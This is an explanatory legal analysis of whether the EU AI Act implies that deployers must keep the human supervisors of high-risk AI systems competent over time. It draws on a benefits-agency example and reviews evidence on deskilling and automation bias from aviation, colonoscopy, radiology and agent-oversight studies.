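# Implied legal duties to maintain human supervisory competence for AI systems

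## What does it mean to keep human supervisors of AI competent, and where could a duty to do so come from?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as border control or access to public benefits. One of these duties is human oversight, which means that someone must be able to monitor a high-risk system, understand its output, and overrule or stop it. The supervisor is the person an organisation assigns to this task. Supervisory competence is the ability to notice when the AI is wrong or outside its limits and to correct, override or stop it.

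The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, but it has no rule on how supervisors keep that competence once the AI does the routine work through which they acquired it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out this gap and notes that the Act also does not specify how to verify competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, attributes the problem to a loss of practice, since people build and keep their competence by doing the work that the AI has taken over.

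Courts and regulators often derive duties from provisions that do not spell them out, so the Act could imply a duty to maintain supervisory competence even though it does not state one.

### A benefits agency and its caseworkers

Consider a public agency that decides claims for social benefits. It buys an AI system that reads each application, compares it with official records and recommends that the agency grant, reduce or refuse the benefit. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and signs the decision. Before that, the same caseworkers read the files, worked out the entitlement and wrote the decisions themselves. Now they spend most of the day approving correct recommendations.

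Suppose the rules on counting a lodger's rent as income change after two years, and the vendor is late in updating the system, so it begins to refuse claims that the agency should grant. A caseworker who still works out some entitlements by hand has a fair chance of noticing. One who has only approved recommendations for those two years may not, even though both passed the same training course when the agency hired them.

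The Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers, which Article 3 of the final text from the Council of the EU defines. The provider is the organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it itself under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that commissions its own system and runs it under its own name is both, and has both sets of duties.

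The agency's system is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which a system that scores individual claimants may well do. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification make clear that including a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn the output.

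### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. Its fourth paragraph lists what supervisors must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the caseworkers, the list comes to this:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, such as a sudden run of refusals for people with lodgers;
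- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what a "low confidence" flag on a claim does and does not mean;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar.

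Some of these abilities require much more skill than others. A caseworker can press a stop button without knowing any benefits law, but she needs to know a good deal of it to decide that a particular refusal is wrong, and without that judgement the power to override is of little use to her. The list names automation bias but not deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It also omits the ability to decide a claim without the system, although someone who can no longer tell what the right decision would have been may be unable to detect "unexpected performance" under point (a).

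Article 14 governs design. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that supervisors *can* do these things, and it cannot do much about who sits at the screen two years later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides the labour in the same way, with Article 14 binding providers and Article 26(2) obliging deployers to choose skilled people. A duty to maintain competence therefore has to come from somewhere other than Article 14 alone, and there are three candidates:

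- Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".
- Article 17 obliges the provider to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and responsibilities that ensures compliance with the Act.
- Article 72 obliges the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and review of experience with a system after its release.

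Only the first of these binds the agency as a deployer. The other two bind the vendor, which does not employ the caseworkers and may never meet them.

### Competence at appointment and competence over time

The agency can check that a caseworker is competent when it appoints her by looking at her qualifications, her years of deciding claims and her score on the vendor's course. None of this is evidence of her ability two years later, because the new job may not exercise the skill that the old one built. The essay on the World Economic Forum's site criticises the Act itself on this ground, arguing that Articles 4 and 14 assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability.

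Article 26 has deployers "assign" oversight to people who have the competence, which is an act done at a particular time. In the summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers use the system "with competent human oversight", which is a condition that lasts as long as the use does. The Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force, but the difference in wording shows how easily a reader can move from one meaning to the other.

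Lost skill is only one way a supervisor can fail. Gan and Gan distinguish it from two others: an expert may not have followed the current situation, or a reviewer may defer to the tool. A caseworker who knows benefits law well may approve a wrong refusal because the system is usually right. Another may check every recommendation carefully and still miss the error because she no longer remembers how the income rules work. A warning on the screen might help the first caseworker but not the second, who needs practice or retraining. The distinction matters legally because Article 14(4)(b) covers the first caseworker expressly and the second only by inference.

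Gan and Gan also offer a simple model of competence over time, in which future capacity equals the present capacity that survives plus any new practice and training that has begun to take effect. The delay before training takes effect is a problem for an organisation that plans to retrain people when trouble comes. If an organisation loses 10 percent of its capability in each period, and new training takes four periods to count, then it must start with 1.372 to keep a capability of at least 1 throughout. Three rounds of loss occur before the training helps, and 1.372 × 0.9³ is about 1. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the rate of loss for benefits caseworkers. But at any positive rate, an agency that has exactly enough competence today and plans to start training when the need arises will fall short for a while.

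Caseworkers could stay competent without doing all the old work if simulated claims, independent diagnosis of sample files or designed exercises preserved their skill. Whether these methods do so is a question of learning outcomes, not course hours. An argument for a duty to maintain competence is therefore not automatically an argument for a duty to keep a certain amount of manual work.

### How a duty can be implied

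An express duty is stated in the words of a law, while an implied duty follows from those words by interpretation. An implied duty binds as fully as an express one. If the Act implies that the agency must keep its caseworkers competent, then an agency that lets their skills fade breaks the law, even if it has good records of their original appointments. If the Act implies no such duty, regular practice is sensible management but not a legal requirement. In practice, an implied duty is more open to dispute, because a regulator who relies on one must first persuade a court that it exists.

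Lawyers interpret EU legislation by three methods, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies all three to a code for developers of general-purpose AI models. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, systematic interpretation draws on the surrounding provisions and related law, and teleological (or purposive) interpretation is based on the provision's purpose. Two general principles of EU law also apply. Under the principle of effectiveness (*effet utile*), a court prefers the reading that lets a provision achieve its purpose. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure should not impose more than its aim requires.

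For the agency, these methods do not all support the same reading. The ordinary meaning of "have the necessary competence" could cover either a single check at appointment or a lasting condition. Purpose favours the lasting condition, because oversight under Article 14(2) aims to prevent or minimise risks that emerge when a system is in use, and a wrongful refusal harms a claimant as much in the third year as in the first week. Effectiveness strengthens that argument. Proportionality limits what follows from it, because a duty to stay competent need not include a fixed number of practice hours.

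Context is the most contested of the interpretive methods because the legislator recently amended a neighbouring provision. Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. An agency could argue that a legislator who was reducing the training burden cannot have meant to impose an implied duty of continuous upkeep. A claimant could answer that the legislator relaxed the rule for AI in general and kept the stricter wording for high-risk systems. The claimant's argument seems stronger, since Article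 26(2) still requires competence that is "necessary" for the task and contains no similar disclaimer. But the amendment makes it harder to use Article 4 as support for the duty.

Readings that stay close to the wording are narrower. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the deployer's general obligation to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty in Article 26 covers only passive observation and suspending the system when risks arise.

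Since the arguments differ in strength, a plain yes or no would hide too much. Four steps are enough to grade them:

| Step | When a duty belongs there | Example for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The words of the law state it. | Assign oversight to caseworkers who have the necessary competence. |
| Strongly implied | The words allow it, and without it the provision would fail at its purpose in ordinary cases. | Give caseworkers time to read the file, since otherwise they could not use their power to override. |
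| Weakly implied | The words allow it and the purpose favours it, but the provision still does useful work without it, or another provision points the other way. | Record the reason for every override. This would help the agency monitor the system, but it has other means of doing so. |
| Not required | The words exclude it, the law places it on someone else, or nothing in the text supports it. | Have a second caseworker confirm each decision. Article 14(5) demands two people only for certain biometric identification systems. |

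The more specific the supposed duty, the harder it may be to imply. A duty to keep caseworkers competent may be easier to imply than a duty to test them every year, which in turn may be easier to imply than a duty to have each of them decide ten claims a month without the system. Legislators can write that last kind of rule explicitly when they want it. As Gan and Gan note, a US airline pilot may not serve without three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. The AI Act has no comparable rule for supervisors.

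### When the duties start to apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the national authorities were late, as were the harmonised standards, European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and Council therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates apply directly to Articles 14, 17 and 26. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same dates.

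No regulator or court has yet had to decide what Article 26(2) requires over time, so any grade on the scale is a forecast of what they would decide. The Commission may give an official view before any court rules, because the amended Article 96 includes Article 26 among the provisions on which it is to issue guidelines. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, in the meantime, contracts settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. In February 2025, the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to the problems of AI evidence.

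The agency may have even longer. If a system is already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private insurer with an old, unchanged system has no such deadline and could remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. If the agency installs its system early in 2027, its caseworkers could spend more than three years approving recommendations before Article 26 binds the agency. Some caseworkers hired in that time will never have decided a claim on their own, so the agency would have to build their competence before it could maintain it.

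## Do people who supervise AI lose the skill to do it?

A caseworker at the benefits agency can approve a wrong refusal because of deskilling, because of automation bias, or because she joined after the system arrived and never learned to decide a claim. Practice may restore a lost skill, and more time for each claim may counter automation bias, but a caseworker who never learned the rules has to learn them before she supervises the system.

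The agency could tell these cases apart by asking caseworkers to decide some old claims without the system. Caseworkers with automation bias would do well, while those who had lost the skill or never had it would do badly. Separating the last two groups would require a similar test from before the system arrived. Researchers seldom have all of these measurements, so a result that looks like deskilling often has another possible explanation.

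### Pilots who rely on automation

The worry about deskilling is older than today's AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions, but operators are still needed when those conditions occur. Aviation researchers later tested how well airline pilots fly by hand.

In a simulator study cited by Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly manually. Earlier research on skill retention also found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones. This difference matters for supervisors of AI, whose work is almost entirely cognitive.

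Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach, a guided descent to the runway, by hand. Recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. The study compared pilots with one another, so those who practised more may already have been better or keener. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a long career as proof of present ability.

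### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most cited evidence on AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using software to detect growths at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

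The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. That left 1,443 examinations by 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

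The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed at the turn of the year could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the diagnostic waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or haste alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those earlier figures had been unusually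 good by chance.

In the months after the introduction, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also lower than the 28.4 percent they had found without it before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI was making up for part of a loss it had caused. But heavier workloads, or patients with fewer adenomas to find, would also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without the software.

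Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Nearly half of their examinations in the second period were still done without AI, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. The researchers' own explanation is that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is a change in attention, which reminding or resting a doctor might reverse faster than retraining would. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors spend less effort on the part of the task that the tool does reliably and more on the rest. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to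 audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of work with the AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly in a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, without AI, with it, and without it again, so each doctor served as their own comparison. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

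| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three improved. The trial is larger than the Polish study and better designed to track individuals, but it cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent. These doctors also did no better with the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The doctors estimated polyp size themselves, which is less reliable than a laboratory finding.

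*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline. The researchers' centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms and followed detection for three years. In 4,712 matched examinations, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. But Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, and that the two groups of patients may not have been alike. The group examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8 percent against 0.7 percent), and these were so large, about 20 millimetres on average, that the software is unlikely to have caused the difference. Okumura's team concede the problem in *Reply to Henry and East*, and add that studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population and method for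 definitive conclusions.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the doctors worked under different conditions. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had months of unaided work in which to recover, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The benefits agency is closer to the Polish case, since its staff will not have had months of unaided work before the system fails. The Norwegian result is more useful for deciding how to remedy a loss, since it suggests that a period of ordinary work without the system might be enough.

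Both studies also differ greatly from the caseworkers' situation in how much of the task people still do themselves. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel, while the software marks places to look at. A caseworker who approves recommendations no longer does the main task. If lack of practice erodes skill, she is at far greater risk of losing hers than the doctors in these studies.

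### People who learn with AI at hand

Some of the agency's caseworkers will have no earlier skill to lose. For them, the relevant studies are about learning, and these include randomised trials. In the best known, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares the main trials, reports Shen and Tamkin's summary finding that those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The engineers with AI also did not finish the task significantly faster.

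How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin reviewed the engineers' screen recordings and found that those who engaged with the material kept most of the learning, while those who handed the work to the assistant lost it. But the engineers chose how to work, so the ones who delegated may have been less interested in the library from the start.

The results of other trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also depended on how people used the tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision and found the opposite overall result, with access to an assistant raising later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most. Those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to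 it. In further trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance at the time but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

Medical trainees can also gain from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. With only three doctors in each group and no random assignment, the difference may come from the individuals rather than their training. But software that repeatedly marks suspicious spots could plausibly teach a trainee where to look. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer on each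 inspection, although the records of inspection time were incomplete.

These trainees had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, so the software added to their practice rather than replacing it. A new caseworker at the agency whose only task from the first day was to approve recommendations would be in a position closer to that of the engineers who delegated, except that she would have had no choice.

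None of these trials measures whether people can still supervise an AI system after years in the job. Gan and Gan make this point about Shen and Tamkin's result, which they treat as evidence about how skills form, not how they decay.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to test than deskilling, because researchers can plant errors and count how many people catch them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced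 radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

The radiologists knew how to read mammograms. Their results with correct suggestions are only partial evidence of this, but the drop is too large and too sudden for lost skill to explain. Experience gave them only some protection. The size of the effect would probably differ in a real clinic, where suggestions are wrong much less often than twelve times in forty and mistakes have consequences for patients.

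People can also miss problems because a system fails to flag them. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. A caseworker whose system flags suspicious claims faces the same risk if she stops looking closely at the others.

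Training may not solve this. In one trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not measure whether it helped, but the course clearly did not fully protect them from bad advice. The problem is also not specific to AI, since physicians did about equally badly when other researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert.

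Sánchez grades most of this evidence, including the Polish colonoscopy result, as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a design with obvious weaknesses. The review finds direct evidence on lost skill only in the Polish study, although the Norwegian trial had appeared several weeks before the review's search began.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, for example by reading files, running programs and sending messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can read them, and repeatedly prompt them for permission to continue. People tire of this and approve without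 looking. They also do less of the underlying work, lose track of what the system is doing and exercise their own judgement less often. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use the responses of these worn-down supervisors to train the next system.

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues support their claims about tiredness and shortcuts with direct evidence about agents. Programmers have described how dull it is to watch over an agent, and a study of experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For the loss of skill, the paper relies on older research on automation, studies of people who use AI for other tasks, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This evidence makes it reasonable to predict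 that people who supervise agents will lose skill, but it doesn't measure their ability before and after a long period in the role.

The claim also combines problems that develop at different speeds. Approval fatigue can set in during an afternoon and may be gone the next morning, whereas recovering a forgotten skill takes practice. Oversight itself may not cause the damage. A caseworker who works out the entitlement herself before she looks at the recommendation is practising her skill while she oversees the system. The evidence gives more reason to worry about oversight that consists of little more than approval. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the design of the work matters, since they ask deployers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying task.

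### The premise for a legal duty

The claim that people who supervise AI lose their skills is too strong a premise for arguing that the law requires an agency to maintain those skills. If a claimant makes it in court, the agency can cite the Norwegian trial and the trainees who did better after learning with AI. The Polish study would not be enough to overcome that evidence, especially since it describes itself as a source of hypotheses.

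It is easier to defend the more modest premise that when an AI system has taken over the work through which people practised, their competence at appointment is no longer reliable evidence of their competence now. The pilots' results support this premise, because recent practice was a better guide than total experience. The colonoscopy studies do not contradict it, because the doctors who kept their skill were still doing the examination themselves. The agency would have to argue that caseworkers who only approve recommendations also keep their skill, and the Norwegian trial does not support that argument. Thin evidence of harm would not help the agency much either. As Sánchez observes, researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

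The modest premise also supports only a modest duty. On that premise, the agency has reason to check whether its caseworkers can still decide a claim, and to act if they cannot. The premise does not establish how many claims a month they should decide by hand, since nobody has measured how much practice preserves the skill.

The case is simpler for caseworkers who never learned the job. Even without evidence of deskilling, an agency can see that someone who has never worked out an entitlement may lack the "necessary competence" when it assigns her to oversight. Experiments show automation bias more directly than deskilling, but they support a different kind of duty. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might not have done better after a refresher course in reading mammograms, so a claimant whose caseworker knew the rules and approved the refusal anyway should ask how long the caseworker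 had to look at the file.

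## Must a deployer keep its supervisors competent after appointing them?

Article 26(2) requires the benefits agency to choose supervisors who "have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no interval for checks and does not mention refresher training, but it supports a duty that lasts beyond the appointment. The agency must always have competent people in the role, and it can do this by keeping its current caseworkers in practice or by giving the role to someone else.

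### What the words require

A supervisor's competence presumably has to last after her appointment, because the verb "have" governs competence, authority and support alike, and the other two have to last. If an agency gave a caseworker the power to override the system when it appointed her and took it away six months later, nobody would accept that it still complied. Nor would it be enough to give her time to read the files during her first week only. An agency that wants to check competence only once could point out that "assign" can describe a single act, but "assign" is not the verb that governs competence. The agency could also reply that it controls authority and support, whereas a skill can fade without anyone deciding that it should. That is a good reason to give the agency a fair chance to notice the loss, but it does not justify leaving the caseworker in place afterwards.

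Ordinary rules of this form work the same way. If a haulage firm may entrust its lorries only to drivers with valid licences, it breaks the rule when it lets a driver carry on after he has lost his licence. Competence declines gradually, so the agency's rule is harder to apply than the haulier's.

Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately. If completing a course proved competence, the word "competence" would add nothing, so the agency cannot rely on certificates alone, even though they are likely to make up most of its records.

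The word "necessary" may be the most important one in the sentence, because it refers to what a supervisor needs for this system, in this use, at this time. When the rules on lodgers' rent change, a caseworker who knows only the old ones no longer has the necessary competence. The same can happen when the vendor extends the system to a new type of benefit. The requirement changes even if nobody's skill declines, so this part of the argument does not need evidence of deskilling.

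Treating "assign" as a single act would also make a claimant's protection depend on how the agency writes its rota, and it should not. An agency that draws up a new rota every month would have to check competence monthly, because each rota would be a new assignment, while an agency with permanent posts would check once in a caseworker's career.

In the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers "before putting into service or using" a high-risk system. Article 26(2) has no such limit on timing. The agency can make a similar comparison, because Article 26 specifies a period for some duties, such as the minimum of six months for which deployers must keep a system's logs, but sets none for checking competence. This is evidence against an implied duty to check at fixed intervals, but much weaker evidence against a continuing duty.

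### The argument from effective oversight

The wording therefore favours a lasting condition without settling the matter. The argument from purpose has five steps:

1. Article 26(2) requires the competence that human oversight needs, and Article 14 sets out what human oversight involves. The abilities in Article 14(4) are therefore the yardstick for a supervisor's competence.
2. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively during the whole period of its use.
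3. Some of the abilities, above all noticing anomalies and deciding to disregard an output, depend on knowledge of the underlying work. The vendor cannot build all of that knowledge into the screen.
4. If the supervisor no longer has this knowledge, her oversight is not effective, however well the vendor designed the system and however carefully the agency chose her.
5. A reading that allows the agency to leave her in place would let the system run without the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 are meant to secure. Under the principle of effectiveness, a court should prefer the reading that avoids this.

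An agency would probably object to relying on Article 14(1), because Article 14 binds the vendor and concerns design. But the vendor designs the system for a competent supervisor, whom someone has to supply, and only the deployer chooses supervisors. Recital 73 of the Act (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) also connects the system's design to its supervisors' competence. It describes human oversight as a way of dealing with a system's impacts over its lifecycle, and it expects the people to whom oversight "has been assigned" to have the necessary competence. The assignment is in the past tense and the competence in the present, which suggests that supervisors must still be competent after they are appointed. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but it can help a court choose between two readings of an article.

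There is a different objection to the appeal to effectiveness. The principle helps the claimant only if the narrow reading would defeat the provision, and a check at appointment still keeps out people who never had the skill. How much that achieves depends on the deployment. A hospital that tries out a triage tool for four months, with nurses who still assess patients themselves, loses little by checking them only once. The benefits agency will use its system for years, and its caseworkers will do little but approve recommendations, so a single check might protect claimants well in the first month and hardly at all by the third year. The agency's situation is probably more typical, since organisations usually buy such systems to take over routine assessments for a long time.

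### A similar argument about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use the same technique to derive a different duty. Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias but binds only providers, although deployers control several of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. Article 26(2), which binds deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lawyers should read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to determine which competence, training and support are "necessary". Legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in binding text, so deployers should also have to make supervisors aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. The two scholars call this reading possible and, in their view, plausible.

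Their first step is the same as the first one above. Their condition that the deployer control the causes fits lost practice even better than it fits automation bias. A vendor can influence bias through the interface, for example by showing the recommendation only after the caseworker has entered her own view. It has much less influence over how many claims she decides without the system, because the agency divides up the work.

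Their argument from what legislators named does not extend to deskilling, because the Act mentions automation bias but not deskilling. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the drafting history to explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias in the text. They do quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", but that warning did not reach the final recitals. A claimant could cite it to show that legislators were thinking of lost practice when they required human oversight. The agency could answer that they considered it and left it out. But the claimant does not really need the quotation, because Article 14(4) lists abilities, and a supervisor can lack an ability for any reason, including one that nobody thought of.

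Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about results is more useful to her. They argue that a vendor has not done enough by merely telling supervisors that automation bias exists, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the standard, and the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. The same reasoning applies to an agency that never checks whether its caseworkers can still detect a wrong refusal. It could truthfully say that it knew of no incompetent supervisor, but only because it had not checked. A duty to remove incompetent supervisors therefore needs a duty to look for them. No court has adopted either conclusion, and Laux and Ruschemeier wrote about awareness of a bias, not about skill.

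### The deployer's freedom to organise its resources

Under Article 26(3), the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 do not affect the deployer's freedom to organise "its own resources and activities". Staff time and training plans are resources and activities, so the agency could argue that no regulator may dictate whether or how it keeps its caseworkers competent.

The agency can choose how to keep its supervisors competent, but not whether to do so. Under the same sentence, its freedom is for implementing the oversight measures that the provider indicates, so it does not extend to having no competent supervisors. The agency can rotate caseworkers between manual and AI-assisted claims, use sample files, maintain a small unit that still decides claims unaided, or recruit experienced staff from elsewhere.

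Article 26(3) is still an obstacle to more specific duties. If a regulator read Article 26(2) as requiring each caseworker to decide ten claims a month by hand, it would be making a choice that Article 26(3) leaves to the agency. The paragraph also preserves deployers' other obligations under EU or national law, so the agency must still provide regular training if another law requires it.

### When the vendor's instructions prescribe training

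A duty to keep supervisors practised can also arise expressly, through the instructions for use that a provider must supply with a high-risk system. Article 14(3)(b) allows the provider to rely on oversight measures that it identifies and the deployer carries out. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions.

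If the vendor's instructions require each supervisor to decide twenty sample claims a quarter without the system, and to retrain if she gets more than two wrong, the agency has an express duty to arrange the tests and any retraining. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that the duty to follow instructions extends to complex oversight mechanisms. That doubt is reasonable where the instructions are silent or vague, but harder to maintain where they spell out the mechanism, because Article 26(3) assumes that deployers implement the measures the provider indicates.

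The weakness of this route is that it depends on what the vendor chooses to write. Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions to state what maintenance the system needs and how often, but Article 13 does not require a training interval. The agency may therefore learn when to update the software but not when to retrain the people who supervise it. A vendor might leave out quarterly exercises because they make its product more expensive to run than a competitor's. A vendor that fears liability may instead fill the instructions with demands that no agency can meet, so that any failure looks like the customer's fault. An instruction to "ensure that operators are suitably trained" would add almost nothing to Article 26(2).

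The agency still has a duty under Article 26(2) even if the instructions do not mention refresher training. The two paragraphs impose separate obligations, and following the manual does not make a supervisor competent if they cannot recognise a wrong refusal. An agency that wanted certainty could ask the vendor to write a training programme into the instructions, but it would then take on an obligation that it could otherwise dispute.

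### Updating the impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The benefits agency is therefore covered, but a private company that uses AI to screen applicants for its own vacancies generally is not.

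The assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight in line with the instructions for use. Under Article 27(2), a deployer that considers any element of the assessment out of date must take the necessary steps to update it. Suppose the agency's first assessment describes its supervisors as experienced caseworkers who decide claims every day, but three years later half of its supervisors have never decided a claim. The description is now false, and the agency must correct it.

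This duty requires the deployer to correct a document, not to restore its supervisors' skills. It applies only when the deployer "considers" something out of date, so an agency that never examines its caseworkers may never trigger it. The duty can still help a claimant indirectly, because an agency that has recorded that its supervisors no longer decide claims themselves can hardly argue that it had no reason to check their competence.

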